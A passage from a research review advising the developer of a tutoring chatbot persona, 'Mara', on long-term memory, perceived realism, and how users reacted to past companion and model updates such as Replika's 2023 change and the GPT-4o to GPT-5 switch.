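A longer paper on the same deployment, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), gives examples. One person explained something in the morning and had to "list it all over again" later that day. PAIR treated another person's event from three days earlier as current, even after a correction. Someone also mentioned activities at sign-up that they did only occasionally, and PAIR treated these as regular habits.

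PAIR's design may account for some of these failures. Its memory was a note of at most 150 words, which a second model rewrote after each evening session, so at lunchtime the note didn't yet cover that morning. The note also kept only the two most recent corrections, so a third could push out the first. Mara's software could avoid both problems by saving facts as soon as Sam mentions them and storing corrections permanently. This wouldn't help if the model received the right fact but didn't use it, a separate failure that appeared in the recall benchmarks.

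Memory also produced some of the best moments. One participant had told PAIR about going straight home after work and feeling inactive, then started visiting a café. PAIR later recalled the new routine and called it a good change. Another participant was surprised that it remembered a small detail they had mentioned only once. Six people said it had taken their feedback into account.

The average rating of PAIR's helpfulness rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, despite the errors. Nobody used a version without memory, so the rise doesn't show that memory helped. People may have just learned how to use PAIR. They wrote less as the study went on, some because they had worked out what it needed and at least one because its advice had become repetitive. They were paid up to $80 and had scheduled check-ins, so their continued use is weak evidence that they would have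 put up with the errors otherwise.

Quan and colleagues cite research on CareCall, a chatbot for public health check-ins, as evidence that long-term memory can help build familiarity and lead people to disclose more about their health. Cox and colleagues cite work by Jo and colleagues on the same subject, which also found that memory increased privacy concerns. More disclosure isn't clearly a benefit if people later regret what they said.

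Quan and colleagues recommend letting users inspect and edit what the system remembers, see which conversation each memory came from, and mark events as finished. Sam could then correct the date of the test once instead of arguing with Mara about it. But on a shared account, the mother could see on the memory page that Sam wants to drop chemistry. The developer would need to give each person a separate login, or at least a separate code, before adding this page. When Mara is unsure of a remembered date, she can ask whether it still holds before planning around it.

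### Whether any of this makes a chatbot feel more real

Most of these ratings don't measure realism. Engagement, intelligence, comfort and trust may all contribute to it, but one can change without the others. In the flossing study, engagement rose but participants' wish to continue didn't change. In the PAIR study, people's sense of being understood had little to do with how accurately the system had estimated their emotions.

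Rahman and Desai measured how human the chatbot seemed, and found that a medium level of personality made it seem more human than a low level. Kuhail and colleagues' authenticity score is harder to interpret because it averages ratings of authenticity, human-likeness and clear purpose. Some students called the conscientious adviser authentic because it didn't pretend to be human, so a chatbot could score higher either for seeming like a person or for being openly a machine. The flossing interviews offer the most direct evidence linking memory to realism, since people described paraphrased references as natural and human-like, but only five people from each group were interviewed.

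Long-term evidence is also scarce. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that most research on AI in mental health still consists of single-session or short studies, which rarely include follow-ups. In the studies that did follow people up, earlier improvements shrank or disappeared. Both the appeal and the discomfort of being remembered could fade in the same way.

Mara's developer can ask pupils about realism directly. After several lessons, they could rate how much it felt like talking to a particular character, then answer two open questions: "Were you ever unsure what Mara meant, or who she thought you were?" and "Did Mara mention anything you wish she hadn't?" The open questions matter because an average rating can hide a single remark that upset someone.

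### The choices compared

| Choice | Possible benefit | Risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the persona often | Users see a closer match to the described character | The chatbot ignores the user and sounds scripted | Fair for consistency, weak for quality: Shea and Yu had 30 users per version and one short chat each |
| Give it a medium personality | Higher ratings than a low one, including for trust and human-likeness | May not suit people who want more or less character | Fair against a low personality, weak against a high one: Rahman and Desai tested one task |
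| Make it warm or outgoing | Seems more authentic than a conscientious manner | Can seem unreal or too informal | Fair for authenticity, weak for trust: Kuhail and colleagues had 43 students and no version without a personality |
| Let users adjust it | Can fit the person and the task | Rude settings, or changes that users don't notice | Weak: Jayasiriwardene and colleagues had no fixed personality for comparison |
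| Paraphrase earlier remarks | Seems more engaged, intelligent and natural | Can embarrass people or distort what they said | Fair for engagement and intelligence, weak for naturalness: Cox and colleagues in 2023 used random groups but a scripted chatbot |
| Quote earlier remarks | Seems more engaged and intelligent; holds people to their own words | Can feel mechanical or intrusive | Fair for engagement and intelligence, weak for privacy, where one question in six showed a difference |
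| Promise to remember | More enjoyment and wish to continue if factual questions come first | Less comfort than a promise to forget if emotional questions come first | Limited: Cox and colleagues in 2025 had two short sessions and no neutral introduction |
| Promise to forget | More comfort when emotional questions come first | Less sense of a relationship; dishonest if the data remain | Limited, from the same experiment |
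| Rely on long-term memory | Some people feel known | Forgotten facts, outdated events and corrections that don't last | Good that errors occur, weak on whether memory helps overall: Quan and colleagues had 19 people and no version without memory |

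## Changing the persona or model of a chatbot people already know

Mara's developer will eventually change her persona or memory, or replace the model she runs on. Most of what researchers know about how users react to such changes comes from two natural experiments, events that let researchers compare users before and after a change they didn't arrange. In February 2023, the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic roleplay. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o from most users.

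### Two updates and the posts that followed

Replika removed the feature worldwide and without warning after Italy's data protection authority, citing risks to minors, ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), companions that used to return a user's advances now replied "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company let anyone who had signed up before February go back to their original companion.

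OpenAI advertised GPT-5 in advance but gave most users no choice about the switch from GPT-4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) cites a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, the company brought GPT-4o back as an option. When it later retired the model, Fortune (2026) reported that some users were trying to build their own version at home.

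In *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), De Freitas's team classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each product's update. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". Boles (2026) summarises the results in *Chatbot attachment issues*.

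These figures measure the language people used and are not diagnoses, and people who post on Reddit about a chatbot are probably among its heaviest users. The percentages also count posts rather than people. Suppose that 13 of every 100 Replika posts were negative before the update. If unhappy users then posted four times as often and everyone else posted at the same rate, 52 of 139 posts would be negative, or 37%. That would nearly match the real increase without any contented user having become unhappy.

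The updates very probably set off the complaints. In an earlier and smaller sample of Replika posts, De Freitas's team found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update. For ChatGPT, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 Reddit posts about AI models for *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* and found that discussion of OpenAI was already growing more negative, but only by about 0.12 percentage points a week, or about half a point a month.

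The same researchers compared posts from before and after each release and found that new models don't always upset people. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts | Main topics afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | The forced switch, removed features, worse performance |
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Coding, helped by the wider release of Claude Code |
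| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Errors and downtime as new users arrived |

DeepSeek R1 caused a larger rise in negative posts than GPT-5 did, mostly because newcomers couldn't get R1 to work. A rise in negative posts therefore isn't evidence of grief unless someone has checked what the posts are about.

### An imagined update, with and without a way back

To test cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment, reported in the 2024 preprint, in which they asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that the company had updated their app that day. They randomly assigned participants to read either that the companion thought and acted as before, or that it had lost interest in deep interactions, rejected attempts to hang out and was cold. They also randomized whether participants read that the company allowed users to return to "the original AI companion".

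Participants then rated six statements, two each about mourning, about devaluing the app and about identity discontinuity, which is the perception that the companion's identity has not continued through the change. The two identity ratings correlated at 0.86, so they captured nearly the same judgement. Average mourning, on a 100-point scale, was as follows:

| Companion after the update | No way back | Way back |
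|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Colder | 50.6 | 39.0 |

A colder companion raised mourning by 42 points when users had no option to restore the original and by 23 when they did. The option reduced mourning only among people whose companion had changed. It nearly doubled mourning among those whose companion hadn't, and it made no significant difference across all participants. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the offer made people suspect a hidden change. The wording may have contributed, because a promise to bring back "the original" implies that the present companion is something else. The offer also didn't remove the sense of loss. Among people who received it, the cold companion still scored 70 for identity discontinuity, compared with 23 for the unchanged one.

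Random assignment supports the narrow causal claim that reading about a colder companion made people expect to mourn more. They might misjudge how they would feel after living with the change for a month. Real users also have to notice a change before reacting to it, whereas the participants read a description of one.

The role of identity is less certain. In the researchers' statistical model, identity discontinuity accounts for about 31 points of mourning, with a 95% interval from 23 to 39. But they varied the companion's behaviour, not people's sense of its identity, and they measured that sense on the same page as the mourning, so someone upset by the scenario might have agreed with every gloomy statement. The researchers also departed from their registered plan. They had expected the way back to soften mourning after people perceived a loss of identity, but concluded from the data that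 it made people less likely to perceive the loss.

Evidence from real losses supports the same conclusion but is only correlational. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of Replika users shortly after the 2023 update, in which those who perceived more discontinuity reported more mourning and worse mental health. In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (2026), Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of altered or lost companions and also drew only tentative conclusions about associations.

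### A lost identity or a lost feature

An update can take away something useful or enjoyable, or it can change a familiar character. If Mara stopped sending progress reports, Sam's mother could replace her with any tutor that sent them. But if Mara kept sending reports and began to gush, Sam might feel that Mara had gone, however useful her replacement was. The Replika and GPT-5 updates each made both kinds of change at once, so an angry post could be about either.

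The best evidence for a lost identity comes from comparing mourning with disappointment. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing Replika (74.9 out of 100) as by losing their favourite app (75.4). But they expected to mourn Replika more than the app or any other technology, and only a pet more than Replika. If users saw a companion as just a set of features, their mourning and disappointment ratings should have followed the same pattern.

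Users' complaints also refer to a particular companion. Two of the researchers read 100 posts from the earlier Replika sample that software had labelled as sad. They found that 60 connected the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 of the 100 to losing it altogether. In the GPT-4o protest, one user wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." OpenAI later said that it had built GPT-4o's warmth into newer models, but *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* reports that people with companions told Semafor the new models didn't communicate in the same way. Semafor spoke to only four people, but users who missed warmth as a feature, rather than a particular companion, should have been easier to satisfy.

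The evidence that people object to losing features is strongest for ChatGPT. Lai analysed 1,482 posts on X from 381 accounts that used #Keep4o, the slogan of a campaign to save GPT-4o. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, 6% did both, and the rest did neither. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also found complaints about broken writing and coding routines alongside posts about a lost companion.

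A second imagined update, this time an improvement, helps to separate the two readings. De Freitas and colleagues gave 302 companion users one of three descriptions:

| After the update, the companion | Identity discontinuity | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| is unchanged | 18.4 | 13.9 |
| understands language much better | 45.7 | 21.4 |
| can talk to thousands of users at once and love hundreds of them | 57.2 | 40.0 |

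Better language skills made the companion seem considerably less like itself but caused little mourning. Learning that it loved hundreds of other people raised discontinuity by only 12 points but mourning by 19. So a change of identity alone doesn't explain the grief. People seem to mourn when the companion's place in their life changes for the worse, as you would also expect from Strohminger and Nichols's work on human identity.

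Part of the protest was about users' lack of choice, rather than the chatbot's identity or features. Lai found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were more likely than others to make claims about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. Some overlap between choice and rights is unsurprising, since the two topics are close. Still, a developer could anger people by giving them no say in a change, even if the character were perfectly preserved.

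How much grief researchers find depends heavily on whose posts they read. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, collected 150 posts from the first 48 hours after GPT-4o's removal and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese ones and 38% of the English ones. The sample is small, and Naito coded it with the help of GPT-5, the replacement that people were complaining about. The evidence suggests that people who use a chatbot as a companion experience such a change more as damage to a relationship than as the loss of a feature. It isn't enough to estimate how many of ChatGPT's users felt that way.

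### Whether the new model was colder

Users who protested often said that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by running three OpenAI models through the same 14 scripted conversations, five times each. An LLM judge scored each reply from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
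| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |
| Weighted total of six measures | 9.07 | 9.20 |

The differences in empathy and in the total were not significant. Keeman and Keeman conclude that empathy did not change, which is more than their data can support. They used their own product as the judge, and the scores were so close to the maximum that there was little room for a difference to appear. They also used the API to test GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than GPT-5, rather than the version people had met in ChatGPT in August. Besides, a reply can acknowledge someone's feelings in a voice that the person doesn't recognise.

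The results are more useful as a warning that a total score can hide opposing changes. The new model got better at detecting danger and worse at withholding advice, and the weighted total barely changed.

Another comparison shows why a developer should read the replies as well as the scores. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (Shang and Liu, 2025), which used AI models as its main researchers, reported a warmth score of zero for GPT-5. But GPT-5's replies had an average length of 8, compared with 1,018 for GPT-4o, so failed requests are a more likely explanation for the score than a cold personality.

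### Updating Mara

The table sets out a procedure for when the provider is about to retire the model that Mara runs on, and gives the support for each step.

| Step | What the developer does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the old version running | Saves its instructions, settings and memory store | A practical requirement, since the later comparisons need both versions |
| 2. Rerun the identity tests | Puts the same fresh-session questions to both versions, and to the old one twice | Fair that scripts reveal differences (Keeman and Keeman); none that passing prevents distress |
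| 3. Compare the fixed features | Checks each feature in the identity specification separately | Fair: a total hid opposite changes in the same study |
| 4. Ask people who know Mara | Shows regular users unlabelled replies from both versions | Advice from De Freitas and colleagues, without a test |
| 5. Tell users what will change | Gives a date, what stays and what may differ | Weak: advance publicity did not prevent the GPT-5 protest |
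| 6. Switch a random half first | Asks both halves the same-agent questions | Naito proposes gradual rollouts, without a test; random order would at least measure the effect |
| 7. Decide whether to offer the old version | Weighs relief against doubt and safety | One experiment with an imagined update; mixed evidence from real ones |
| 8. Ask again some weeks later | Repeats the questions and reads complaints | Fair that reactions change: complaints eased after GPT-5.1 (Rahimzadeh and colleagues) |

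The results of the third step might look like this (the numbers are invented). Each figure is how many of 20 fresh sessions met the specification.

| Fixed feature | Old Mara, first run | Old Mara, second run | New Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught for thirty-one years in Leeds | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Asks for an attempt before helping | 19 | 20 | 12 |
| Says she is an AI when Sam sincerely asks | 20 | 20 | 20 |
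| Refuses to help with dangerous experiments | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| Dry, brief manner | 17 | 16 | 9 |
| Total out of 100 | 95 | 95 | 81 |

The two runs of the old version show how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. The new Mara gives answers away in eight of 20 sessions and loses her manner in 11, even though a total of 81 may look tolerable. The developer should rewrite the persona text for the new model and test again before users talk to her. Users already try this kind of repair themselves. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that people write behavioural instructions to keep a companion stable through model updates. In the Reddit community that *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) describes, some members managed to move a companion to GPT-5, while others thought it almost impossible.

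The announcement can be short: "From Monday, Mara will run on a new model. Her teaching rules and her notes on your lessons stay the same. She may phrase things differently, and you can tell us if something seems wrong." It shouldn't call the old version "the original Mara", because that word may have influenced the results of the experiment. The developer should also publish smaller changes with their dates. Members of the same Reddit community reported that a companion's personality changed even when the model version stayed the same, and without a record neither they nor the company could tell a real change from an imagined one.

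The old version is the hardest decision. Offering it cut mourning by 11.7 points among people who imagined a colder companion and added 7.7 points among those who imagined no change. If a share $p$ of pupils experience the new Mara as colder, a general offer reduces average mourning only when

$$11.7\,p>7.7\,(1-p),\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>0.40.$$

The threshold is rough, because it comes from one imagined scenario about companions and gives a small worry for many pupils the same weight as a deep loss for a few. Still, it suggests that a company shouldn't automatically offer the old version to everyone. Mara's developer could offer it only to pupils who report a problem, although nobody appears to have tested whether that avoids unsettling the rest.

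Being able to return to the old version can also prolong the loss. In *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn studied Reddit posts about the end of relationships with AI companions. People who thought a change was reversible tended to get stuck in repeated attempts to fix it, while those who had chosen to end the relationship themselves showed more closure. These patterns in people's posts don't prove that the hope of reversal caused the difficulty, but they are a reason to give the old Mara a firm closing date and let pupils decide when to switch before then.

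Safety alone can be enough reason to replace a model. In Keeman and Keeman's script about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for detecting a crisis in the early part of the conversation, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. If Mara's old model missed signs like these in her pupils, who are about 15, and the new one caught them, the developer should withdraw the old version even if pupils liked it better, and work on making the new one sound like Mara.
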